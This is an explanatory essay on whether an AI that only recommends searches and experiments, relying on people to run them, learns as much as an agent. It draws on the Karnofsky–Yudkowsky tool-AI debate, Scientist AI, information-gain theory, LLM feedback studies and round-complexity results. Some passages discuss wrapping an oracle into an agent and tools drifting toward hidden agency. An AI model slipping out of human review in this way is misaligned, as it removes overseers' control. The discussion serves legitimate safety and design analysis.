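# Can an AI that only recommends searches and experiments learn as much as one that runs them?

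## The dispute: tools, oracles, agents and who gathers the information

An AI system can take whatever data people give it, or it can work out what it most needs to know and request it, for example by asking for a web page, a label for a photograph, a medical test or a laboratory experiment. Each request is a query. A system that picks its queries well usually learns more from the same number of answers than one that takes data as they come. That gain in knowledge or accuracy is its informational advantage.

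Choosing a query and carrying it out are separate jobs, and designers can give them to different parties. An agent is an AI system that carries out its own chosen actions and sees their results without a person in between. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, including "what should we look at next?" (In the theory of query algorithms, "oracle" means nearly the reverse, the source that answers the queries.) If an oracle proposes an experiment, a person has to run it and report what happened, an arrangement called a human relay. The oracle then lacks execution autonomy, the power to run a chosen search or experiment without a person doing or approving it. People who say that agents learn faster than question-answering systems often have both jobs in mind, but an oracle gives up only carrying out the query.

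### The tool proposal

The idea of an advanced AI that reports and never acts owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange by phone and email, he raised it with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI. The institute's staff expected a very powerful AI to be an agent with goals. Karnofsky asked why it could not work like Google Maps, which compares routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He wrote the design out as a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score.

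Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described tools and agents as working in two steps, of which only the second differs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool displays A with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software.

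Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "oracle" because the oracles he had read about were systems with goals of their own, which people hoped to control, while his tool had no goals. This difference affects whether a system's answers might manipulate its users, but not who gathers the data. Tallinn cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of AI systems into oracles that answer questions, genies that fulfill wishes and sovereigns with an open-ended mandate. Karnofsky replied that he thought of his design as "a form of Oracle".

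Critics had objected that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a few safe, preset ways of getting more, such as calls to Google's search service. If more data would help, the tool prints out what to collect, how and why, so the proposal included a human relay from early on. People could later drop particular steps of review, one domain at a time, once they had seen those steps work.

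Karnofsky was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. In a passage that survives in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that even a question-answering AI needs goals to "plan its acquisition of knowledge". That may be true, but a system can print such a plan without carrying it out.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a planning oracle and an agent would look much alike inside, since both need a predictive model of the world and a way of searching for good plans. He meant this as a warning that oracles are not simple to make safe, but if the insides are alike, an oracle should also be able to choose its queries about as well as an agent. He also argued, against Karnofsky, that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars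 change their fuel mix this way because getting human advice would take too much effort or add too little. He admitted that he had not got far in saying precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion.

Tallinn had already pointed out that a short program could turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out each answer. He expected competing groups to feel strong pressure to write that program, if only to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky accepted this but thought the pressure hardly mattered, since in his scenario the first group to switch on such a system would have a decisive lead anyway. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that a similar pressure arises in the tool's own proposals. The tool may be the most effective resource its owner has, so the best plan within the owner's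 resources will tend to use it.

### Gwern's argument that agents also know more

The essayist Gwern makes the fullest case against confining AI to advice in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's first argument is economic. Agents get things done without waiting for people, and by Amdahl's law the slowest step in a process limits how much the whole process can speed up. Gwern also argues that agents will be better at inference, or working out what is true, because a system that has learned to choose actions well can use the same skill to choose what to learn from.

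Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, and it then behaves exactly as a tool. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(s) the quality of the results that strategy s brings. Every member of T is also a member of A, so

max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T.

Where actions are useless the agent ties with the tool, and where they help it can win.

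The inequality holds, but it allows a tie, and Gwern says that a reader may accept the proof and still think tools and agents equal in intelligence. It also concerns the best available strategy, which a real system has to find. Gwern therefore adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a horizon long enough to make exploration worthwhile. The proof does not quantify the gap or address what happens to the set T when people are ready to run any query the tool prints and type back the answer.

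Gwern supports the stronger claim, that agents do much better, with results from statistics and machine learning. A sequential trial, in which researchers check results as they arrive, can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial would use. A design that shifts effort toward whatever proves hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that spreads effort evenly. On one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reduce its error to ε, while a learner given random examples needs on the order of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, an error of one in a thousand then takes about ten examples instead of about a thousand.

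These large gains all come from using earlier observations to choose later ones, and none depends on who takes the measurements. In a sequential drug trial, for example, doctors treat the patients, and a written rule determines when the trial stops.

### Which actions an oracle has to give up

Gwern uses "action" broadly, to cover anything a system decides about its own working or does in the outside world. His list of actions includes some choices that an oracle is free to make and some that it isn't.

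| Kind of action | What the system decides | Where the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Which parts of an input to spend computation on | Inside the computer |
| Adaptive computation | How long to keep working on a problem | Inside the computer |
| Training choices | How fast to adjust, which stored examples to study next | Inside the computer |
| Network design | The architecture and settings of a successor model | Inside the computer |
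| Active learning | Which new item needs a label | In the world: someone must supply the label |
| Search for data | Which images or videos to fetch from the web | In the world |
| Adaptive experiments | Which treatment or movement to try next | In the world |

An oracle, a system confined to answering questions, can make all the choices that take effect inside the computer. These include attention, longer computation on hard cases and automated network design, which together account for a large share of the research that Gwern cites. Active learning is a borderline case. In its common form, the program picks the photograph it is least sure of and a human annotator labels it, so a human already gathers the information the program requests.

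Even some of Gwern's examples of action in the world happened inside a computer. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern classes the self-play as action external to the agent, but the games were simulated, under rules the programmers knew completely. Karnofsky wrote in his emails to Tallinn that a specialized program can learn by fast trial and error wherever people can simulate its environment, but that learning general intelligence this way would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world.

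In the remaining cases, no computation can produce the answer, so it has to come from observing the world. In Gwern's example of a robot arm, a record of random movements will contain almost no successful grips, so a learner that only studies the record has almost nothing to learn from. It has to try its best guess, see what happens, and try a better one. Gwern concludes that a tool "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset", and that collecting more data for it would probably help little, because people would supply more of what it already has.

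The conclusion follows only if people collect the data without consulting the tool, but Karnofsky's tool recommends what to collect. Gwern's argument is strong against a system that nobody asks about its own ignorance, but daily consultation makes it much weaker. Gwern comes close to conceding this in a footnote about Google Maps. Google Maps proposes routes, drivers follow them, and their phones send back data on the resulting traffic, so the supposed tool learns from the effects of its own advice. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" as a criticism, and the worry is reasonable, but the example also shows that a system can get this feedback while people do all the driving.

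### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research program built on such a loop. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the founders of modern deep learning. The paper defines agency in terms of intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the means to act on the world. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has intelligence but no goals or affordances. Its world model generates causal theories that might explain the data and assigns each a probability. Its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities.

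In research with such a system, people start with some observations, and the system forms competing theories that fit them. It then samples from possible experiments, favoring those likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. Humans perform or simulate the sampled experiments. The results are added to the data set, the system updates the probabilities of the theories, and the cycle repeats. Bengio and colleagues would also have Scientist AI filter out proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments.

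Scientist AI is meant to start afresh with every question and carry no memory from one to the next. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. Yet their research cycle depends on new observations coming back. These requirements are compatible if results enter the shared data set as facts about cells or materials, without a running record of what the system has tried and why. A human researcher would miss such a record, and the paper does not estimate how much its absence would slow the system's learning.

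The paper by Bengio and colleagues reports no trial of the cycle it proposes. Its evidence that science can progress without agents comes mostly from specialized models, especially those that predict how proteins fold. These models show how much a system can extract from data that people have already collected, but they are a poor test of experiment selection because predicting a structure does not involve proposing the next measurement. The paper establishes that a non-agent can choose experiments, but not whether it learns as fast as an agent in the same laboratory.

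### How much of intelligence comes from acting at all

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that AI systems get most of their knowledge from acting. Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, compares a language model to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it and has no destination of its own. Training such a model means predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in existing text. In the discussion under the post, he estimated that this prediction takes 99.9% of the computation for a model like GPT-3.5, with a light layer on top that turns the predictor into a chatbot. He doubts that action could contribute more because nobody can take trillions of training steps if each has to wait for an action and its reward.

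Barak thought of tools and agents as specialized for different work, and he did not deny that agents are useful or that companies would build them. His figure describes the models of 2023, and it measures a share of computation rather than ability. Text is such a rich source because people ran the searches and experiments and wrote down what they found. A model can learn very efficiently from that record by predicting it, which gives an oracle and an agent the same strong start, but prediction cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

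In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler separates learning from acting in a different way. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and treats agents as one class of product among them. He uses self-driving cars to show how learning might work in that setting. Each car sends its experience to a central developer, who trains one system on the pooled data and returns the improvement to every car. With N cars on the road, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time one car would need. The system that learns therefore need not be the one that acts. People could also supply data to a central learner, though in Drexler's example the data come from machines that act.

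Drexler's position on decisions is close to Karnofsky's. He argues that AI systems that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He makes an exception for fast tactical work such as missile guidance and financial trading, where delay means losing. He counts biomedical research among the broad tasks that need no general-purpose agent, because it divides into many specialized jobs, and law and ethics already require human oversight of several of them. But a research program contains thousands of small choices about what to try next, and Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions leaves it unclear which kind these are.

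### What remains to be measured

Gwern's view has proved the better forecast of what people would build. In the 2023 forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter already thought it was winning, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. Agents are in wide use as of late 2026. The practical question now is what would be lost by limiting a system to recommendations when someone has a reason to do so.

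That cost depends on a loop of four steps.

1. **Choose.** The system selects the next query.
2. **Run.** Someone or something carries the query out.
3. **Report.** The result goes back to the system.
4. **Update.** The system revises its beliefs and chooses again.

An agent handles all four steps, while an oracle handles only the first and last and leaves a person to run the query and report the result. The person may be slow, leave something out of the report, or decide that a query isn't worth running. These problems can recur with every query, so the number of queries matters as much as the size of each problem. A one-day delay per query adds three days to an inquiry that needs three queries one after another, and almost three years to one that needs a thousand.

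## How a system chooses its next question, and why a perfect relay would lose nothing

An oracle leaves running the queries to a person, but it still chooses each query and updates on the result, which are both computations. How well it does them depends on its model of the world and the results it receives, not on who ran the query. So if the person runs every query exactly as proposed and reports everything, an oracle should learn as much from each query as an agent that runs its own.

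### What a question is worth

A system can estimate a query's value before anyone runs it. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much the query is predicted to reduce uncertainty on average. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician D. V. Lindley.

Let θ stand for the unknown theory, x for an experiment and y for its outcome. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, which comes to 1 bit for two equally likely options and 0 for a certainty. Then

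EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | x, y)],

where E is the average over the outcomes that the system thinks possible. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes the same quantity from the other side, as the amount by which knowing the theory would reduce uncertainty about the outcome:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[H(y | θ, x)].

Both expressions equal the mutual information between theory and outcome, a measure of how much either one reveals about the other.

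Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.1 if the second is. A positive result raises the first theory's probability to 0.9, and a negative result lowers it to 0.1. Either way 0.47 bits remain, so test A provides 0.53 bits of information. Test B comes out positive with probability 0.6 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second. It leaves 0.97 bits, so it provides only 0.03. A person would have to run test B at least 19 times to expect as much information as one run of test A provides.

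These values are only as good as the system's own predictions. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *BoxingGym* that the formula assumes a correct model of how outcomes arise, which is generally not available. Always choosing the query with the largest immediate gain can also be shortsighted. For example, calibrating an instrument may reveal nothing about either theory but make every later measurement more informative. A system would need to look several steps ahead to choose calibration first.

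### Training a system to propose experiments

Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, would choose experiments by this measure. Nobody can list every possible experiment and score each one, so the design uses two neural networks. An estimator predicts the information gain of any experiment it is given, and a generator proposes experiments, favoring those with a high predicted gain. The training data for the estimator are synthetic:

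1. The current generator, in an exploratory mode, proposes a candidate experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, giving more probable theories a better chance.
3. It draws an outcome that the experiment might have if that theory were true.
4. It computes how much more probable the outcome is under that theory than overall, takes the logarithm of this ratio, and trains the estimator to predict the result.

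Test A shows why this works. Whichever theory the system draws, the outcome fits it nine times in ten. When it fits, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, and its logarithm is 0.85. Otherwise the ratio is 0.1 to 0.5, and its logarithm is −2.32. The average over many draws is 0.53, which is the information gain of test A. An estimator trained on many such draws learns to predict this average, and the generator can then learn from the estimator without simulating every combination of theory and outcome.

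Nobody has to perform a real experiment during any of this training.

### The equivalence argument

Call the record of past queries and results the history, hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ). A strategy is a rule π that turns the history into the next query:

xₜ₊₁ = π(hₜ).

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) defines its discovery program in nearly this form. Its rule also takes a memory and a list of live hypotheses as inputs, but the program builds both from earlier results. The rule doesn't refer to who ran the experiments.

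If an agent and an oracle start with the same record and use the same rule for choosing queries, they choose the same first query. The agent runs it, while the oracle prints it and a person runs it. Because the experiment and the world are the same, each outcome has the same probability in both cases, so the two histories have the same probability distribution after one result. The same reasoning applies to every later query. After any number of queries, the agent and the oracle therefore hold equally good data and can draw equally good conclusions. With a perfect relay, the two tie, which Gwern's inequality between agents and tools allows.

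Some systems already separate choosing experiments from running them. One is Albert, a research program that the British funding agency ARIA built and described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Albert divides its work among several roles played by language models. A "Director" picks the next hypothesis to test, and a "Technician" runs the experiment under instructions not to invent a research plan. A person could replace the Technician without changing what the Director reads.

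If an oracle learns less than an agent with the same strategy, the loss must come from delay, the number of rounds spent waiting for answers, imperfect reports, or refusals to run a query.

### What the argument assumes

The person has to report everything the agent would have observed, including error messages, odd smells and failed attempts, because the rule for choosing the next query may depend on any of it. The person must also be willing and able to run every query that the agent could. No one could do this for a robot arm that adjusts its grip many times a second, because they couldn't pass the readings back in time.

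This also requires that the thing being tested stay the same between the proposal and the test. If a web page changes or a cell culture dies in the meantime, the oracle gets an answer to a slightly different question. And the argument applies only to the number of queries, not the time they take. A hundred relayed experiments can teach as much as a hundred automated ones, but an automated laboratory may finish a thousand in the same time.

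The remaining assumption is that the oracle has the same strategy as the agent. Gwern holds that systems learn to choose good data by learning to choose good actions. If a good strategy comes only from practice, a system that has never acted might ask worse questions than the agent, even with a perfect relay.

### Learning to choose without having acted

An oracle can practice on relayed results, but people would have to run a great many experiments to train it. So it matters how much a system can learn by studying experiments that others chose.

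Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), using small simulated systems of five variables, some of which influenced others. They trained a neural network purely to imitate an expert. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used what it had learned to push one variable as high as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training examples, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test. The network still discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination was absent from its training.

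The network had to be able to intervene during the test, since observation alone was not enough, but it could have done so through a human relay. The expert's method was simple and close to optimal, so the experiment shows that a system can pick up a good strategy from a record, but not that it can invent a better one.

A system might do better than its examples by calculating the value of each query. Igoe, Grand and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific built something close to the Scientist AI generator for biology, described in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They trained one model to judge the probability of a hypothesis from published results and another to simulate the outcomes of experiments. For each candidate experiment, their program generated one outcome that supported the experiment's own hypothesis and one that did not,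 estimated how much each would reduce uncertainty about the main question, and weighted the two reductions by the probability of each outcome. They tested it on 512 unseen cases in each of three areas of biology, with 16 candidate experiments per case.

The first experiment this program chose yielded 0.155 bits on average. Igoe and colleagues also asked language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to pick an experiment directly, and the best result was 0.062 bits. Random choice yielded 0.023. Their own trained model did no better than the others when asked to pick directly, so the gain came from doing the calculation. The size of the advantage is less certain, because a version of their own belief model also did the scoring. The program beat Opus 5 only slightly when measured by how quickly belief moved toward the right answer. Still, both of the program's models had learned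 from experiments that other people had chosen and run, and that was enough to select informative ones.

### Do language models use the results?

In the equivalence argument, the agent and the oracle both learn from the results of each search or experiment. Several researchers have asked whether language models learn from results at all. A model might choose good experiments based on its training data and ignore the results.

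Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by giving models false results. The models had to find genes that cause a particular change in a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model named 128 genes out of more than 18,000, and a program looked up their measured effects in an existing data set. In a second condition, the program shuffled the effects among the genes before reporting them, so the feedback looked normal but contained no usable information.

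In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version at the biotechnology company Owkin. It had 800 runs of ten rounds each, with 100 genes per round from a library of about 8,000. They looked for effects on ten features of cell appearance and added a condition in which the model received no results. The table gives the average number of hits, meaning genes with the desired effect. The first three rows come from Gupta and colleagues' study, averaged over five data sets, and the last two from the Owkin study. The tasks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

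| Model | True results | Shuffled results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 | not tested |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 | not tested | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 | 18.4 | 20.4 |

The three older models did no better with true results than with shuffled ones. The true results did contain useful information, at least in the tests with Llama and Qwen, because the better of two standard statistical search methods, using the same model's internal representations of the genes, found more hits than the model itself on nearly every data set. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, found almost nine more hits with true results than with none. When it found one member of a protein complex that had the desired effect, it went on to test the others. Shuffled results led it to test the wrong families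 of genes, and on the three hardest targets it found between about a quarter and two fifths fewer hits with them than with no results at all. Accurate reports therefore matter more for a model that learns from feedback, since false feedback can mislead it.

Wainrib and colleagues also tried a version that kept a running list of hypotheses, with a confidence level for each. It averaged 31.4 hits, only 2.1 more than the version that received the full log of results and reasoned afresh each round. The version with the list also received more data about each gene, so the list may have added even less than 2.1 hits. On this task, at least, a complete log of results seems to matter much more than a record of past reasoning. This is relevant to Scientist AI, which would keep no memory between questions.

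BoxingGym tests the choice of experiment and the use of its result separately. Gandhi and colleagues built ten simulated environments, on subjects from animal growth to moral judgment, and let six language models run up to ten experiments in each. They compared the information gain of each chosen experiment with that of the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o's choices came closest to that standard. Qwen-2.5-32B made good predictions in some environments, although it chose less informative experiments. More experiments usually reduced a model's errors, but in a task about immediate and delayed rewards they increased them. Background knowledge sometimes hurt performance, because a model would start with a strong assumption and keep it even when the data contradicted it.

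Kabra and colleagues got much better results from a weak model by building a program around it. In LLM-AutoSciLab, language models propose competing explanations, and the program picks the experiment for which the explanations' predictions differ most. It then fits each explanation to the new data and checks whether the fit is stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, the program recovered the correct form of 67.6% of the laws in NewtonBench, a set of simulated physics problems with altered laws. GPT-4o-mini alone recovered 6.5%, even though it could also choose its own experiments. Part of the difference comes from an equation-fitting tool, which recovered 24.1% without choosing any experiments. But removing the rule for selecting experiments lowered performance substantially on all three benchmarks, and the strongest rival methods needed roughly two to five times as many queries to match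 the full program. The simulators returned data without noise, unlike real laboratories.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 worked from the same prompts, but only the newer one clearly benefited from feedback. About 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed after seeing results were missing from the library, against 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the program replaced them with genes chosen at random. Even if the older model had inferred something useful from the results, many of its choices were never tested. The newer model differs in many other abilities too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

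Later models do respond to evidence. ARIA placed models in five virtual worlds with invented scientific laws, so they couldn't recall the answers from training. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 worked out all five rules of the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out two, but neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. Igoe and colleagues measured belief changes directly and found that every model they tested moved in the right direction on average, but too far. One small untrained model made changes about eight times larger than the evidence justified.

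The tasks also differ. In the Owkin study, related genes often had similar effects, so finding one hit made it easier to find others. The prompt listed the most common name prefixes among the hits, which left the model with less pattern-finding to do. The study also ran ten rounds instead of five, and the advantage of feedback grew with each round.

Sometimes another part of the system has already learned from the results. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, had Opus 5 adjust a statistical model that predicts how well altered proteins work, across 36 data sets with 96 new measurements in each of six rounds. Repeated feedback to Opus 5 brought no detectable gain over a single recommendation at the start, though the data could not rule out a small gain. The statistical model retrained on the new measurements in both conditions, so the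 system as a whole learned from results even when Opus 5 saw none. A smaller test in *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the results that guided one part of a search program while other parts kept the true ones, and also found no clear difference.

Results are also useless if they arrive after all the decisions have been made. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave three low-cost language models a simulated year in a greenhouse with four compartments, where each crop took half a year to grow. Readings taken while the crops grew didn't improve the final choices of the models, or those of a statistical method that beat all three. The language models had planted in two synchronized batches, so the readings never changed what they planted.

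All these weaknesses affect choosing and updating, which an oracle does itself, so they would hold back an agent just as much. A model that ignores results could list all 640 of its gene choices in advance, and a human relay would lose no information. A model that learns from every round needs each round's results before choosing again, so a slow or careless relay does more harm as models get better at using results.

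## How many rounds of questions are needed

An oracle can print a list of queries for people to run all at once, then read all the answers before it writes the next list. Each such batch is a round. The oracle waits only once per round, and there may be far fewer rounds than queries.

Computer scientists count queries and rounds separately. The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of queries that will solve it, and the round complexity is the smallest number of rounds. An adaptive method chooses later queries based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive method fixes all its queries in advance and so needs only one round. Usually a method can save rounds by asking more queries. This is useful for an oracle whose queries are relayed by a slow human, and for some problems it takes very few extra queries.

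### Learning a threshold

In Gwern's toy problem, choosing examples reduces the number of labels needed from a thousand to ten. Items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a hidden threshold separates the two labels. A passive learner gets labels for random items and needs about 1/ε of them before some are likely to fall within ε of the threshold. An active learner asks for the middle item's label, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Ten labels are enough for ε = 0.001 because ten halvings divide the line into 1,024 parts. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this method, binary search, as the standard example of what active learning can gain.

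A learner that chooses its own items saves few labels unless it can see some labels before choosing the remaining items. If it requests labels for 999 evenly spaced items all at once, it saves almost none. With two rounds it needs only 62. The first 31 locate the threshold within 1/32 of the line, and 31 more inside that stretch locate it within 1/1,024. Adding a second round therefore cuts the number of labels by about 94%, and adding eight more rounds saves only another 52.

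### One cut-off among a million positions

Suppose a program has gone through 1,000,000 versions, and one of them introduced a bug that stayed in every later version. Testing a version shows whether the bug was introduced in that version or an earlier one.

If people test m evenly spaced versions in one round, they divide the candidates into m + 1 blocks, and the results show which block contains the first faulty version. The next round divides that block in the same way. Each round shrinks the number of candidates by a factor of m + 1, so m queries a round for r rounds are enough to search N positions whenever

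(m + 1)^r ≥ N.

No other choice of m tests per round can beat this. Once one version has the bug, all later ones have it too, so m tests can come out in only m + 1 ways. Over r rounds there are at most (m + 1)^r different records of results, and each of the N positions needs its own record. For a million positions, the rule gives these totals:

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
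| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Going from 20 rounds to six costs 34 extra tests, while going from two rounds to one costs 998,001. An oracle that can have nine tests run at once loses very little here by waiting for people six times. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, proved that searching n sorted items in k rounds takes on the order of k·n^(1/k) queries, even for methods that make random choices. ("On the order of" means leaving out constant factors.)

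They also studied searching an unsorted list, where choosing queries based on earlier answers helps little. Finding one item among a million takes up to a million queries in one round, about 750,000 on average in two rounds, and about 500,000 on average with no limit on rounds. A miss rules out only the position checked, so seeing the answers helps only by letting the searcher stop early. On this problem, an agent saves at most half the queries, even compared with an oracle limited to one round.

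### Sorting items into groups

Most inquiries have more than one unknown. Suppose 10,000 items belong to at most ten groups, and each query asks whether two items share a group. Researchers have built systems that put such questions to crowd workers, who can often tell that two items match even when they can't name the group.

Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025), in *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*, worked out how the cost depends on the number of rounds. For n items in at most k groups, a deterministic method with a fixed number of rounds r needs, up to constant factors,

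n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) · k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1)) queries.

For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the formula gives 100 million queries in one round, 1 million in two and about 268,000 in three. With no limit on rounds, the figure is nk, or 100,000. The formula leaves out constant factors, which matter somewhat. For example, a one-round method has to compare all 49,995,000 pairs, about half the formula's figure.

A simple method reproduces the two-round figure:

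1. Divide the items into 100 blocks of 100 and compare every pair within each block. This takes 495,000 queries.
2. Each block contains at most ten groups, so pick one representative of each group in each block, at most 1,000 in all. In the second round, compare representatives from different blocks, which takes at most 495,000 more queries.

The total is 990,000. The three-round figure comes from starting with smaller blocks, of about 27 items, and then applying the two-round method to the representatives. Black and colleagues showed that on the order of log log n rounds are enough to reduce the number of queries to the order of nk. For 10,000 items, log log n is about 4 in base 2. The best earlier method that used so few queries took k − 1 rounds.

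People can also search for several cut-offs in the same rounds, though more cut-offs take more queries. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) studied points in d dimensions whose labels depend on which of k boxes they lie in. This amounts to finding about kd separate cut-offs. With 10,000 points and two boxes in five dimensions, their formula gives about 10,000 queries in one round, 630 in two and 300 in three.

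Experiments that change one thing to see its effect on others follow a similar pattern. In *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, Choo and Shiragur (2023) asked how many such interventions it takes to learn which of n variables influence which. The best guarantee for a one-round method is to stay within a factor of order n of the ideal number, while a fully adaptive method can stay within a factor of order log n. For each number of rounds in between, they found a method and proved that its guarantee is the best possible.

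### Trials in batches

Clinical trials already work in rounds. Doctors treat a group of patients at the same time, then use the results to design the next trial. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how much worse this works than learning from each patient before treating the next.

In a bandit problem, a learner makes T choices among K options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The usual measure of loss is regret, which is the total reward expected from always choosing the best option minus the total expected from the learner's actual choices. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, giving each to half of 1,000 patients has a regret of 50 cures.

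Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, found that with M batches, the smallest worst-case regret that a method can guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

Ignoring √K and logarithmic factors, a learner that runs a million trials in one batch has a regret of about 1,000,000. Two batches reduce this to 10,000, three to about 2,700 and four to about 1,600. A learner that sees every result before its next choice has a regret of 1,000. As in the partition formula, each extra round roughly halves the gap in the exponent. About log log T batches therefore match the fully sequential learner on this measure, and log log T is between 4 and 5 for a million trials.

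In the worst case, the options are so similar that T trials are barely enough to distinguish them. When the options differ clearly, a sequential learner's regret is much lower, growing only like log T, and a batched learner needs more batches to match it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that needs on the order of log T batches. The method tries every remaining option equally often, drops those that are clearly behind, and repeats with a larger batch. For a million trials, log T is about 20, so a person would need to step in perhaps a few dozen times instead of a million.

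Gao and colleagues also let the learner set the size of each batch after seeing earlier results, and found that this hardly helps. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for problems in which similar options have similar rewards.

Regret counts the patients who got the worse treatment along the way, but a laboratory testing materials may only want to find the best material. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) studies this second goal. The number of batches needed depends on how hard the particular options are to tell apart, and one general method uses close to the minimum number of both batches and trials when the permitted chance of error is small.

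### Problems that need many rounds

Larger batches do not always make up for missing rounds. For example, a researcher might have an instrument with five controls, each with 100 settings, and want a combination that no single small adjustment would improve. This is local search on a grid with ten billion points.

Brânzei and Li (2021) analyzed this problem in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*, treating lower readings as better. With few rounds, the best approach is to divide the grid into boxes, measure every point on their walls, and keep the box with the lowest wall point. A downhill path from that point can't cross a wall, because every other wall point is at least as high, so the box must contain a solution. The researcher divides that box again in the next round and measures every point inside the final box. With many rounds, it is better to measure a random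 sample, start from the lowest point found, and keep moving to the lowest neighbor. This takes far fewer measurements, but each step depends on the one before.

Their formulas give these figures for the five controls, leaving out constants:

| Rounds | Measurements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 215,000,000 |
| 3 | 116,000,000 |
| 100 | 6,300,000 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 |
| about 100,000 | 100,000 |

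Adding a second and third round cuts the number of measurements by almost 99%, as in the easier problems. But three rounds still take a thousand times as many measurements as the fully adaptive search, and closing that gap takes tens of thousands more rounds. With a single control, the problem is as easy as finding a cut-off, so the difficulty comes from having several controls. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026) proves that finding a local minimum with certainty in two rounds takes at least 2√n − 2 queries on any connected network of n points, even one with the easiest layout. For a million points that is 1,998, the same as the two-round total for the cut-off.

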